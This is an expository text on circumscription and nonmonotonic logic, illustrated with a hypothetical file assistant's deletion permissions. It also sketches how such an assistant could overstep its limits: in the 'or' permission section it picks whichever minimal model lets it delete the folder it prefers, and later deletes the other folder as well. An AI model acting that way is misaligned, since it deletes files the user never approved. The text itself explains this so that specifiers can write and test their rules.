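McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986) introduced a version of circumscription in which other predicates can vary alongside the minimised one. In a 1985 draft, McCarthy compared this to minimisation in calculus, where the solver chooses the values of the variables to reach the minimum but cannot change the parameters, on which the answer depends. For example, a manufacturer who wants a tin that uses as little metal as possible can choose its height and width, but the volume it must hold is a parameter. When Requested is fixed, it is a parameter in this sense, and the rules give a set of permitted deletions for each possible set of requests.

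In McCarthy's main example, things normally cannot fly, birds are an exception and normally can, and ostriches and penguins are exceptions among birds. He minimised abnormality and let "flies" vary because he wanted the rules to determine what flies. He kept "bird" fixed because, in the situations he had in mind, people decide what is a bird before they decide what flies. If "bird" varied too, his rules would imply that the only birds are penguins, canaries and ostriches. If the predicates for those three kinds also varied, the rules would imply that there are no birds at all, because each bird adds an abnormality.

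McCarthy pointed out that if the rules also state that Tweety is a canary and Joe is an ostrich, we still get the expected answers that Tweety can fly and Joe cannot, even when everything varies. A specifier who checked only those two birds would therefore miss this mistake.

For the file assistant, Requested should be held fixed if something outside the rules determines what the user requested, such as a log that the assistant can consult. The assistant then applies the rules as a definition to whatever the log contains. If it cannot read the log, it cannot conclude anything about d2 and can ask the user. Requested should vary if the rules list every request, so that any request missing from the list was not made.

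Varying a predicate about the state of the disk is more dangerous. Suppose the assistant may delete any temporary folder that holds no personal data, and d1 is temporary:

∀x(Temporary(x) ∧ ¬Personal(x) → Permitted(x))

If Personal varies, the smallest extension of Permitted is empty, which is possible only if d1 holds personal data. The assistant therefore concludes that it does, without opening the folder. If another rule requires the assistant to report personal data to a privacy officer, it will file a false report. If Personal is fixed, d1 holds personal data in some minimal models but not in others, so someone has to check the folder.

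Fixing too many predicates can also block intended conclusions. Perlis and Minker give an example they call "Life and Death", in which something is dead exactly when it is not living, a is living, b is dead, and c is a kangaroo. The aim is to assume that as few things as possible are dead. If "living" is fixed, "dead" cannot shrink, because everything that is not living must be dead, so nothing follows about whether the kangaroo is alive. The conclusion that it is alive follows if "living" is allowed to vary.

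A specifier could easily do the same with "permitted" and "forbidden". Suppose the rules define each as the opposite of the other and permit the deletion of d1. On the three-folder disk, these rules have four models. If the specifier minimises Permitted but holds Forbidden fixed, all four are minimal, so the circumscription rules none of them out. Letting Forbidden vary leaves only the model in which the deletion of d1 is the only one permitted.

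### Rules with exceptions

The rule about requests has no exceptions so far, but rules of this kind usually need them. Brewka and colleagues use the example that professors normally teach. Department chairs are an exception, and because of the qualification problem, no list of exceptions is likely to be complete. The usual solution is to mark exceptions with an abnormality predicate. The rule becomes "a professor who is not abnormal teaches", and the reasoner minimises "abnormal" so that it can assume a particular professor is not abnormal unless it has information to the contrary.

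The equivalent rule for the assistant is:

∀x(Requested(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → Permitted(x))

Suppose the rules also state that d1 is the only folder whose deletion the user has requested. Then d1 must be permitted, abnormal or both, which gives three possibilities. The rule places no constraint on d2 or d3, so each has four possibilities. There are 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 models.

Minimising Abnormal with Permitted fixed leaves eight minimal models, one for each possible set of permitted deletions. In four of them the assistant may delete d1, and in the other four the request is abnormal. So the assistant cannot conclude that it may do what the user asked, even though it has no reason to think the request unusual.

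Etherington, Mercer and Reiter (1984), in *On the Adequacy of Predicate Circumscription for Closed-World Reasoning*, proved that this is a general limit of the 1980 version, which has no varied predicates. If every model of the rules is minimal or has a minimal model below it, the only new conclusions about named individuals are that some lack the minimised property. This version can therefore establish that d1 is not abnormal, if the rules allow that conclusion, but it cannot establish that deleting d1 is permitted.

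Suppose the rules alone do not entail that the assistant may delete d1. Then they have a model in which it may not. Shrinking Abnormal in that model as far as the rules allow, while changing nothing else, gives a minimal model in which the assistant still may not delete d1. So "the assistant may delete d1" is not true in every minimal model. The same argument applies to "Professor Jones teaches" and "Tweety flies", which are the kind of conclusion that default rules are meant to produce.

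Letting Permitted vary removes the obstacle. Abnormal can then be empty, and in all four remaining models the assistant may delete d1. McCarthy complained in his drafts that some theorems on the limits of nonmonotonic reasoning had premises too narrow to matter for AI. He blamed the assumption that every predicate must have its smallest extension, but did not say which theorems he meant. The result of Etherington and colleagues is about McCarthy's earlier formula and is a good reason for the change he made to it.

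They also proved that the 1980 version yields nothing new about which names refer to the same thing. This matters for permissions because a folder can have more than one name. If the rules permit deleting d1, circumscribing Permitted implies that d1 is the only folder the assistant may delete. It does not imply that the assistant may not delete the folder called Archive, since Archive might be another name for d1. The earlier examples worked because they assumed that d1, d2 and d3 were different folders, which a specifier has to state explicitly. McCarthy's solution was to treat the names themselves as the objects and minimise a relation meaning "these two names denote the same thing". He admitted that this placed awkward restrictions on what the rest of the rules could contain.

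### Minimising two predicates at once

Minimising Abnormal with Permitted varied settles d1 but not d2, because it doesn't rule out permissions that nobody requested. McCarthy noticed this limit too, and thought that minimising abnormality covered default rules but not many of his 1980 examples, which aimed to restrict a set to the things that had to be in it. Permissions need the same kind of restriction, so the specifier needs to minimise both Abnormal and Permitted.

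Parallel circumscription minimises several predicates together without preferring any of them. One model beats another if none of its minimised predicates has a member that the other model's lacks, and at least one is smaller. Of the 48 models, two are minimal:

- the assistant may delete d1 and nothing else, and no request is abnormal;
- the assistant may delete nothing, and the request for d1 is abnormal.

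Neither model is preferred to the other, because switching between them makes one predicate smaller and the other larger. A sceptical consequence is a conclusion true in every minimal model. Here, one sceptical consequence is that the assistant may not delete d2 or d3. For d1, the only sceptical consequence is that either its deletion is permitted or the request is abnormal, but not both, so an assistant that acts only on sceptical consequences won't delete d1.

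McCarthy met the same difficulty in an example of Reiter's. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Circumscription yields only that Nixon was abnormal either as a Quaker or as a Republican. McCarthy defended this result on the grounds that it at least avoids the contradiction some other systems produce. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe Nixon, but the assistant has to decide what to do about d1, and parallel minimisation treats an ordinary request the same way as a suspicious one.

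### Ranking the predicates

Prioritised circumscription ranks the minimised predicates and compares models on a lower-ranked predicate only when they have the same extensions for all higher-ranked ones. For example, if Abnormal is ranked above Permitted, a model with a smaller extension of Abnormal is preferred even if its extension of Permitted is larger. If two models have the same extension of Abnormal, the one with the smaller extension of Permitted is preferred.

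McCarthy introduced the method in a 1984 draft of the same paper, using a shorter version of the bird rules. Under the first rule, things that are not abnormal in a first respect cannot fly. Under the second, birds are abnormal in that respect unless they are abnormal in a second respect. The first rule is not meant to apply to ordinary birds, but the second rule is logically equivalent to "every bird is abnormal in one respect or the other", and ordinary circumscription does not favour either abnormality. Ranking the second respect higher makes the reasoner minimise that abnormality first, so ordinary birds are abnormal only in the first respect and the rule against flying does not apply to them.

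In the assistant example, ranking Abnormal first makes its extension empty, since the rules allow that. The request is then ordinary, so the assistant may delete d1, and minimising Permitted next removes every other permission. Ranking Permitted first instead makes Permitted's extension empty, which the rules allow provided the request is abnormal. The assistant then may not delete d1, and minimising Abnormal next leaves d1 as the only exception.

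The table shows what each policy does with the same 48 models.

| Policy | Minimal models | May the assistant delete d1? | May it delete d2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise Abnormal, fix Permitted | 8 | not settled | not settled |
| Minimise Abnormal, vary Permitted | 4 | yes | not settled |
| Minimise Permitted, fix Abnormal | 8 | not settled | no |
| Minimise Permitted, vary Abnormal | 4 | no | no |
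| Minimise both in parallel | 2 | not settled | no |
| Minimise both, Abnormal first | 1 | yes | no |
| Minimise both, Permitted first | 1 | no | no |

Ranking Abnormal first is the only policy that gives the answers most users would expect, and it still allows exceptions. Suppose the specifier adds a rule that any request from an unrecognised device is abnormal, and the request for d1 is logged as coming from one. That request is now abnormal in every model. Nothing requires the deletion of d1 to be permitted, so minimising Permitted removes the permission without any change to the original rule.

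### Why the logic cannot choose the ranking

Both rankings use the same facts and rules, and neither contains a logical error, but they risk different mistakes. If somebody else typed the request on the user's unlocked laptop and nothing in the rules detects this, ranking Abnormal first lets the assistant delete a folder the user wanted to keep. Ranking Permitted first makes the assistant refuse the request even if it was genuine. Which mistake is worse depends on what the folder contains and how much the user minds being refused, and the rules include neither.

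The ranking is more obvious in the bird example because its rules concern nested classes. Ostriches are a kind of bird and birds are a kind of thing, so it seems natural for the rule about the narrower class to take priority. Permitted describes what the assistant may do, and Abnormal describes whether a request is unusual. Neither is a subclass of the other, so the specifier cannot infer their ranking from the predicates alone.

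How often requests are genuine does not settle which predicate to rank first. If 99 requests in 100 are genuine, that might justify ranking Abnormal first for folders that the assistant can restore from a backup. With the same figure, a specifier could still refuse to risk the one case in 100 when the folder is the only copy of someone's research.

A specifier can use different rankings for different actions by giving each action its own predicates. For reading a folder, abnormality might rank above permission, so that an ordinary request is enough. For deleting one, permission might rank above abnormality. But when permission ranks first, the rule about requests never grants any, because every request it covers becomes an exception. The only permissions left are those granted by rules without an exception clause. Such rules also override the blanket prohibition in AOPL. A specifier who wants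 this result for deletions could drop the rule about requests and list the permitted deletions instead.

Rankings are also insensitive to amounts. Suppose the user asks the assistant to clear the disk, and a rule permits the deletion of every folder if that request is not abnormal. With Abnormal ranked first, the assistant may delete everything, whether the disk holds three folders or ten thousand, because the ranking avoids a single abnormality however many permissions that requires. Numerical penalties would take the number of folders into account but, unlike a strict ranking, they would allow other penalties to outweigh the user's refusal.

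### Several kinds of abnormality

If several default rules share a single abnormality predicate, an exception to one is an exception to all of them. McCarthy observed that a bird that cannot fly would then count as abnormal in every other respect too. Suppose the assistant's rules are that requested deletions are normally permitted and that it normally records each request. Any exception to the first rule would also be an exception to the second, so the most suspicious requests would go unrecorded. McCarthy therefore made abnormality apply to particular aspects of a thing, while Brewka and colleagues use a separate predicate for each rule.

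Separate predicates treat the exceptions as unrelated, which is sometimes wrong. In another of Reiter's examples, people normally live in their spouse's city and in their employer's city. One man's wife lives in Vancouver, and his employer is in Toronto. With separate abnormalities, circumscription implies that he lives in one of those two cities. McCarthy was not entirely satisfied with this, because someone who breaks one rule is more likely to break the other too. If both rules shared an abnormality, nothing would follow about where the man lives.

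Requests to an assistant can have the same structure. If someone has taken over the user's account, their requests are likely to be exceptions to several rules at once. With a separate abnormality predicate for each rule, evidence that a request is an exception to one rule does not affect whether it is treated as an exception to the others. The specifier can add a rule that connects them, for example that any request from a hijacked account is abnormal in every respect, but only if they foresee the connection.

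Each layer of exceptions also needs a place in the ranking. If ostriches are normally exceptions among birds, but not always, the ranking needs a third abnormality above the other two. McCarthy suggested giving the aspects a partial order and adding axioms from which a program could deduce the ranking, but in 1984 he had not worked out how. He still hoped that prioritised circumscription would be the most natural and powerful version.

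### Recording the policy

McCarthy provisionally proposed storing the choice of what to minimise in a separate "policy" database, with an entry naming the formula to minimise and every predicate that may vary. He did not want to build the choice into the program, because he wanted the program's knowledge to consist of statements that people could read and change. But he also thought that it could not be an ordinary sentence among the rules. He called this solution somewhat unsatisfactory, partly because anyone who added a new kind of bird would have to update the entry too.

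For permissions, forgetting to update the policy entry can undo the minimisation. In the original three-folder rules, Permitted is minimised and Requested varies, so it follows that the assistant may not delete d2. Suppose somebody now adds a rule that the assistant may delete any folder marked as expired, but does not add "expired" to the policy entry. Predicates missing from the entry are held fixed, so in some minimal models d2 is expired and its deletion is permitted. It therefore no longer follows that the assistant may not delete d2. The new rule has not granted permission to delete d2, but an assistant that acts unless it can derive a prohibition would now delete it.

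Lifschitz later proposed a formalism that describes the policy with axioms in the same knowledge base as the rules, so one can reason about the policy with the same logic. Anyone who can add axioms can also change what the assistant may do without editing any rule about permissions. On the three-folder disk, an axiom that moved Abnormal below Permitted would stop the assistant from deleting d1.

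## Computing the result and testing it for unintended cases

On a three-folder disk, a specifier can find the minimal models by listing every model and comparing them. A disk described by a hundred yes-or-no facts can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ models, about 10³⁰, so a real specification needs a faster method. The form of the rules mostly determines how hard the computation is.

### Applying the rules until nothing new follows

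The easiest rules have no "not" among their conditions and no "or" in their conclusions. This four-line policy, for a disk with folders d1 to d4, is an example:

Requested(d1)

Copy(d1, d2)

∀x(Requested(x) → Permitted(x))

∀x∀y(Permitted(x) ∧ Copy(x, y) → Permitted(y))

The user has asked to have folder d1 deleted, and d2 is a copy of d1. The assistant may delete any folder the user has asked to have deleted, and any copy of a folder it may delete.

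We minimise all three predicates by starting with the two facts and applying the rules repeatedly. The first pass adds Permitted(d1), the second adds Permitted(d2), and the third adds nothing, so the computation stops. The assistant may delete d1 and d2 but not d3 or d4.

This result is called the least model. The rules require every fact in it, so every other model contains those facts too. A set of rules can have several minimal models but at most one least model. The computation is also quick, because four folders allow only 24 possible facts (four requests, four permissions and 16 pairs of copies) and every pass except the last adds at least one.

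Predicate completion, which Keith Clark proposed in 1978, gets the same answer by rewriting the rules. It collects all the ways of reaching a conclusion and adds that there are no others, which turns "if" into "if and only if" (written ↔):

Requested(x) ↔ x = d1

Copy(x, y) ↔ x = d1 ∧ y = d2

Permitted(x) ↔ Requested(x) ∨ ∃y(Permitted(y) ∧ Copy(y, x))

These are sentences of ordinary logic, so an ordinary theorem prover can use them. If the four names refer to different folders, then the user has not requested the deletion of d3 and d3 is not a copy of anything, so the assistant may not delete d3.

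Completion can be weaker than minimisation when rules form a loop. Suppose the specifier adds the facts that d3 is a copy of d4 and d4 is a copy of d3. In the least model, the assistant may still delete only d1 and d2. But for d3 and d4, the completed rule requires only that the assistant may delete both or neither. The two permissions can therefore justify each other, like the goals g3 and g4 when each was needed only for the other. The specifier can fix this by adding a formula for the loop, which requires permission to delete d3 or d4 to come from a request or from a copy outside the loop.

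### Answer set programming

Rules with exceptions need "not". In answer set programming, the specifier could write the rule about requests like this:

Permitted(d1) ← Requested(d1), not Abnormal(d1)

The arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and "not" means that nothing supports the claim that follows it. To test whether a candidate set of facts is an answer set:

1. Remove every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts.
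2. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Compute the least model of what is left.
4. Accept the candidate if it is identical to that least model.

Suppose the program also contains the fact Requested(d1). The candidate with Requested(d1) and Permitted(d1) passes. The candidate with Requested(d1) and Abnormal(d1) fails, because step 1 removes the rule and nothing is left to support Abnormal(d1). The program has one answer set, in which the assistant may delete d1.

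In ordinary logic, the same rule means only that a requested deletion is permitted or abnormal. That is why minimising the two predicates in parallel left both possibilities open. It is also equivalent, in ordinary logic, to this rule:

Abnormal(d1) ← Requested(d1), not Permitted(d1)

When run as a program, the second version gives the opposite result. Its only answer set makes the request abnormal, and the assistant may not delete d1.

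*Compiling Circumscriptive Theories into Logic Programs* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) lists three differences between circumscription and logic programming, the family that includes answer set programming. In a logic program, a predicate's position in a rule affects its priority. Circumscription states priorities separately, so replacing a rule with a logically equivalent one does not change the result. Logic programming also assumes that different names refer to different things, and it minimises every predicate.

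One method translates some circumscriptions into logic programs. Applied to the rule about requests, it gives the first version if Abnormal ranks above Permitted and the second if Permitted ranks above Abnormal. If the two have equal rank, the method cannot translate the rule. It also does not handle fixed predicates, so it would not work for a policy that holds Requested fixed because the requests come from a log. When the method applies, the program stays fairly small, since n clauses produce at most (n² + n)/2 rules.

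### The cost of the general case

To show that a conclusion is not true in every minimal model, a program has to find a model in which the conclusion is false, then check that no smaller model satisfies the rules. Each step may involve searching through exponentially many possibilities, and the program may have to repeat the second search for each candidate from the first. Ordinary entailment needs only the first search.

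Brewka and colleagues report that this problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete when the rules involve only a fixed list of yes-or-no facts. Π₂ᵖ is the class of problems of the form "for every X, is there a Y that passes a quick check?". Here, X is a model in which the conclusion is false, and Y is a smaller model. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated into this one, so it is as hard as any of them. This applies to the worst case, and the four-line policy is much easier.

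With unrestricted first-order rules, no program can confirm every conclusion that follows under circumscription, even with unlimited time. Ordinary first-order logic is semi-decidable, which means that a program can eventually prove anything that follows but may run forever on something that does not. First-order circumscription is not even semi-decidable, because the claim that no alternative extension is smaller involves all possible extensions at once.

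Programs can still handle particular kinds of rules, and sometimes a person can supply the missing step. Brewka and colleagues call one such method "guess and verify". For the rule about requests, with Abnormal minimised and Permitted varied, the specifier might guess that nothing is abnormal and that the permitted deletions are exactly the requested ones. A theorem prover can check that this guess satisfies the rules. Minimising Abnormal must then leave it empty, so the assistant may delete d1.

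A specifier should also check that a minimal model exists. The rule about acceptable backup copies had none, so circumscribing it produces a contradiction, which implies both that the assistant may delete d1 and that it may not. If the specifier replaces "some number is acceptable" with "three copies are acceptable", the rule has a smallest extension, which contains three and every larger number.

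### Restricted languages

Description logics avoid some of these difficulties by limiting what a specifier can write. They describe classes, such as temporary folders, and two-place relations, such as "contains". Lutz, Manière and Nolte (2023) note in *Querying Circumscribed Description Logic Knowledge Bases* that people have used nonmonotonic versions to write access-control policies, among other things.

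Researchers have proved that programs can always answer a standard class of database queries in several circumscribed description logics if only classes are minimised or fixed and all relations vary. "Permitted" meets this condition if it is a class of actions, but not if it is a relation between assistants and folders. Letting every relation vary can also bring back the unfounded conclusion that d1 holds personal data, because the reasoner can change what a folder "contains" to avoid granting a permission.

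Computing time depends heavily on the language. In EL, a simple description logic, basic reasoning without minimisation takes polynomial time. With circumscription, even checking whether a named thing belongs to a class can take exponential time in the worst case. In the DL-Lite family, the time for such checks grows only polynomially with the amount of data if the rules stay the same. A specifier who can express a policy in DL-Lite could therefore apply it to a much larger disk without the time growing exponentially.

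*Adding Circumscription to Decidable Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Lutz and Manière, 2024) studies richer languages under the same condition. For the guarded fragment, which restricts how rules can refer to "all" and "some" things, circumscription raises the worst-case time from double exponential to a level called Tower. No fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, can bound the time at that level.

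Minimising every predicate removes the need to sort them into minimised, fixed and varied ones, but it makes a basic question undecidable. Di Stefano, Manière and colleagues (2025) proved in *Minimal Model Reasoning in Description Logics* that, even in the description logic EL, no program can always tell whether a class has a member in some minimal model. Forbidding certain cycles among the rules makes the question decidable again.

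Checking each thing separately takes less computation. In Di Stefano, Ortiz and Šimkus's *Description Logics with Pointwise Circumscription*, one model counts as smaller than another only if the two differ at a single thing and its relations. Everything that follows from these local checks also follows from ordinary circumscription, but the local checks can miss conclusions when there is a cycle. For example, if the assistant may delete both copies, d3 and d4, withdrawing permission for either one alone breaks the rule about copies, so a model with both permissions passes the local check. Ordinary circumscription would remove both permissions at once.

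### Testing the result

A specifier can test the rules on a small disk before an assistant uses them. After confirming that a minimal model exists, the specifier checks whether each action is permitted in all, some or none of the models, then repeats the check for the minimal models alone.

| All models | Minimal models | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted in all | Permitted in all | The rules grant the permission outright |
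| Permitted in none | Permitted in none | The rules prohibit the action outright |
| Permitted in some | Permitted in all | The permission depends on an assumption, such as that a request is not abnormal |
| Permitted in some | Permitted in none | The denial depends on minimisation, often because no rule grants permission |
| Permitted in some | Permitted in some | The rules and the minimisation leave the question open |

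Only the specifier or the user can say whether each answer is intended. The last three rows deserve the most attention because their answers depend on something the rules do not determine.

### Permission for one thing or another

Suppose a disk holds d1, d2 and d3, and the only rule is that the assistant may delete d1 or may delete d2. There are eight possible sets of permitted deletions. The rule excludes the empty set and the set containing only d3, which leaves six models. Two of these are minimal. In one, the assistant may delete only d1, and in the other, only d2.

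Brewka and colleagues describe a way to check each model without comparing it with the others. When nothing is fixed, the specifier adds to the rules the denial of every minimised fact that is false in the model. The model is minimal if every minimised fact that is true in it then follows in ordinary logic. For the model that permits only d1, the specifier adds that the assistant may not delete d2 or d3. The rule then implies that the assistant may delete d1, so this model is minimal. For the model that permits both d1 and d2, the specifier can add only that the assistant may not delete d3. Permission for d1 does not follow, so this model is not minimal.

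An assistant that acts only on sceptical consequences will delete neither folder. But a programmer could easily build one that uses a solver to find a single minimal model and acts on it. This makes sense in planning or diagnosis, where each alternative may be a valid solution, but here it lets the assistant choose its own permission. If d2 is larger and the goal is to free space, the assistant can use the model that permits deleting d2. It could also delete d2 today and use the other model to delete d1 tomorrow, although no minimal model permits both.

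The right correction depends on what the user meant. If the user approved one deletion and the record does not show which, the assistant should ask. If the user was happy for the assistant to choose, the specifier can write that the assistant may delete either folder as long as it has not deleted the other. Both deletions are then permitted at the start, and making one removes permission for the other. Leaving such cases unresolved also makes testing harder, because ten independent "or" permissions produce 1,024 minimal models.

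### The Yale shooting problem

Minimising change can also go wrong when the specification contains no "or". The best-known example comes from Hanks and McDermott's *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), revised in 1987 as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change. McCarthy had proposed solving it with a rule that facts persist unless something abnormal happens, and then minimising abnormality.

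Hanks and McDermott tested this on a short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. There are four rules:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, and this is an abnormality because the person does not stay alive.
4. Every other fact stays true after an event unless there is an abnormality.

The intended conclusion is that the person dies. But minimising abnormality gives two models:

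| Time | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alive | Alive |
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| Abnormality | Shooting ends the person's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

Every model contains at least one of these abnormalities. If the gun is still loaded after the wait, the shooting causes one; otherwise, the waiting does. Neither model's abnormalities are a subset of the other's, so both models are minimal. We can therefore conclude only that the person is either alive or dead at the end of the story.

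The same thing could happen to the file assistant. Suppose it turns on synchronisation between folder d1 and the user's phone, waits, and then deletes d1. If synchronisation is still on, this also deletes the photos on the phone. In one minimal model the photos are deleted, and in the other synchronisation turns off by itself during the wait. An assistant that plans using the second model will treat the deletion as harmless.

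Hanks and McDermott found the same problem in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic. Ranking predicates does not help, because both abnormalities belong to the same predicate. People reach the intended model by reasoning forwards from the start of the story, whereas the unintended one comes from reasoning backwards from the person's survival.

Yoav Shoham's repair, chronological minimality, builds in the forward direction of time by preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded during the wait, and the person dies. This works for prediction but less well for explaining past events. If the story had two waits and ended with the person alive, the method would imply that the gun became unloaded during the second wait, although nothing in the story favours the second over the first.

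Lifschitz instead proposed minimising abnormality at one point at a time, where a point is a combination of fact, event and situation. The specifier writes a formula that gives priority to earlier points. This form of pointwise circumscription is defined differently from the one later used for description logics.

Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, started from the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, avoided minimisation for worlds in which the effects of actions are fully specified. In the synchronisation example, his approach might use the rule that synchronisation turns off only if somebody turns it off or the phone disconnects. If neither happens during the wait, ordinary logic implies that synchronisation is still on. Whoever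 writes the rule has to know all the possible causes, but can read and correct the list.

McCarthy's *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986) suggested putting any definite knowledge about how long something lasts into the default itself. For example, the default can say that night normally lasts until dawn, so dawn need not be an exception to a rule that night persists. Likewise, if the user allows deletions until Friday, the rule should include that date rather than say that permissions persist and treat Friday as an abnormality.

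Hanks and McDermott were dissatisfied with the first two kinds of repair. Circumscription was supposed to be a simple method that worked for any problem, but now each problem needed its own, separately justified criterion for choosing models. They thought this criterion was the real theory of the reasoning, and that circumscription axioms were usually "hopefully harmless decorations".

### When a rule is missing

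Suppose the user of the four-line policy also wanted the assistant to delete d3, but the specifier forgot to write this down. Under minimisation, the assistant may not delete d3, just as if the user had refused. Checking all the models distinguishes the two cases, because deleting d3 is permitted in some models of the incomplete policy but would be permitted in none if the specifier had written a prohibition.

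A misspelt name can have the same effect. If the specifier writes Requested(d33) instead of Requested(d3), the rules are still consistent, but d3 stays off limits. An error message would be more useful than a refusal, so the specifier should also check every name against the list of folders on the disk.

A denial can also lead to other actions. If another rule tells the assistant to compress every folder it may not delete, it will compress d3 because it lacks permission to delete that folder. The user might then see that the folder has changed and have no reason to suspect the deletion rules.

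Missing rules are more dangerous when they concern exceptions. If the specifier forgets the rule about unrecognised devices and ranks Abnormal first, the assistant will carry out deletions requested from those devices. The specifier should therefore test the rules with requests that ought to fail as well as ones that ought to succeed.

### McDermott's criticism of logicism

McDermott later questioned logicism, the wider programme behind this work. Patrick Hayes had encouraged researchers to write down most of common-sense knowledge in predicate logic. Reichgelt (1987) lists McCarthy, Hayes and McDermott among those who had held the logicist position. In "A Critique of Pure Reason", McDermott (1987) drew mostly negative conclusions about the progress and prospects of Hayes's project. He wrote that he did so with "special pain" because he had promoted the project and co-written a textbook based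 on it.

The replies disagreed about how far McDermott's criticism should go. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott, whose target he took to be the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the right theory of thinking. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough in describing the problems with logic. Hewitt's draft *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) called the critique valuable but somewhat superficial. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, began by asking what logicism was.

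McCarthy remained optimistic. In *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), he wrote that some of McDermott's difficulties were real and others imaginary, and that solving all the problems might take a long time. He also criticised part of the programme himself, writing in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that Hayes's approach to everyday physics was on the wrong track because it made most common-sense reasoning unnecessarily cumbersome.

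Much of this dispute was about whether logic can describe how people think, which a permission policy does not have to do.

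## Checking how far the result depends on the choice of vocabulary

"As few permissions as possible" has no definite meaning until someone decides which predicates to minimise. Two people can describe the same facts in different vocabularies, minimise every predicate in their own vocabulary, and reach opposite conclusions.

Suppose an assistant works with two files, A and B. One vocabulary has the predicates p1, "the assistant may edit A", and p2, "the assistant may edit B". Another keeps p1 but replaces p2 with e, "the assistant may edit exactly one of A and B". Both vocabularies describe the same four situations.

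| Situation | Using p1 and p2 | Using p1 and e |
|---|---|---|
| May edit both files | p1 true, p2 true | p1 true, e false |
| May edit only A | p1 true, p2 false | p1 true, e true |
| May edit only B | p1 false, p2 true | p1 false, e true |
| May edit neither file | p1 false, p2 false | p1 false, e false |

Now the user allows the assistant to edit A, which makes p1 true and leaves only the top two rows. Minimising p1 and p2 selects "may edit only A", but minimising p1 and e selects "may edit both files", because e is false in that row.

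The closed-world assumption has the same problem. Neither p2 nor e follows from p1, so each specifier treats whichever of the two is in their vocabulary as false. These conclusions conflict, because p2 and e cannot both be false if the assistant may edit A.

The predicate e resembles a common way of storing permissions. Many file systems let a folder inherit permissions from the folder that contains it and record only the differences. Suppose a disk holds file A and nine others, and the specifier records whether each of the nine has a different permission from A. Once the user allows the assistant to edit A, the only minimal model lets the assistant edit all ten files.

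When a policy concerns a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, a change of vocabulary can make any model of its rules the only minimal one. To do this, we replace each predicate that is true in that model with its opposite, such as "may edit B" with "may not edit B", and keep the others. Every predicate in the new vocabulary is then false in that model, so no other model is minimal. If a conclusion is false in even one model of the rules, there is therefore a vocabulary in which minimisation no longer supports it. The only conclusions that hold in every such vocabulary are those that follow from the rules in ordinary logic, without minimisation.

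### What the other predicates can define

Doyle (1985), in *Circumscription and Implicit Definability*, connected circumscription to an older question in logic, which is when a set of rules amounts to a definition. Rules implicitly define a predicate P if they leave only one possible extension for P once the extensions of all the other predicates are settled. They explicitly define P if they entail a sentence of this form, where the formula φ does not contain P:

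∀x(P(x) ↔ φ(x))

Beth's definability theorem states that first-order rules implicitly define a predicate exactly when they explicitly define it. So whenever the rules and McCarthy's 1980 formula together leave only one possible extension for "permitted", it can be defined using the other predicates. In the three-folder example with requests held fixed, the definition is that a deletion is permitted exactly when the user has requested it.

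Doyle therefore thought that people using circumscription should try to compute the definition instead of guessing which predicates to substitute into McCarthy's formula. A program looks for a proof that any two predicates obeying the circumscribed rules have the same extension, then extracts φ from the proof. If there is no definition, the program may search forever.

No program can always check in advance whether a definition exists. Doyle's proof uses the rule "either S is true, or S is false and P is true of everything", where S is any sentence that does not mention the predicate P. If S can be true, P could have any extension when S is true, so the rule does not define P. If S is a contradiction, P must be true of everything, so the rule does define it. A program that could always recognise definitions could therefore always recognise contradictions, which is impossible in first-order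 logic.

Doyle also gave conditions under which circumscription does define P. One is that the rules are "monotone" in P, which he equated with P occurring only positively, meaning never under a negation. This is too broad, because "b1 is a block or b2 is a block" contains no negation, yet Doyle used it as an example where circumscription leaves two possibilities. The condition works for rules of the form "if φ, then P", where P occurs only positively in φ, because such rules give P a smallest extension.

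Even then, a unique smallest extension does not guarantee a first-order definition. Doyle claimed that every consistent set of Horn rules gives such a definition, but the rule about copies is a counterexample. It permits deleting a copy of a requested folder, a copy of that copy, and so on. On a disk with four folders, no chain needs more than three links, so the specifier can define "permitted" by listing the possible chains. If the disk may hold any number of folders, no first-order formula about requests and copies can express "connected by a chain of some length". By Beth's theorem, the 1980 formula then cannot determine "permitted" uniquely in every model.

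When circumscription leaves several possibilities, Doyle looked for a disjunctive definition, which is a finite list of definitions of which at least one must be correct:

∀x(P(x) ↔ φ₁(x)) ∨ … ∨ ∀x(P(x) ↔ φₖ(x))

If the user approved deleting d1 or d2, the list has two entries, one in which d1 is the only folder the assistant may delete and one in which d2 is. Doyle showed that such a list exists whenever P has some definition within each model of the circumscribed rules, even if the definition varies between models. If no finite list were enough, the rules would be consistent with denying any finite number of definitions. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, they would then be consistent with denying all of them, so there would be a model in which P had no definition. But no algorithm can always find the shortest list, and Doyle warned that it might have a million entries.

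Some rules have no finite list. Suppose the only rule is that there is a temporary folder that the assistant may delete, and no folder has a name in the language. Minimising "permitted" then leaves exactly one such folder, but nothing in the vocabulary identifies it. Logicians call this definability with parameters, where the parameter stands for the unidentified folder. Doyle was unsure how useful such definitions would be in AI.

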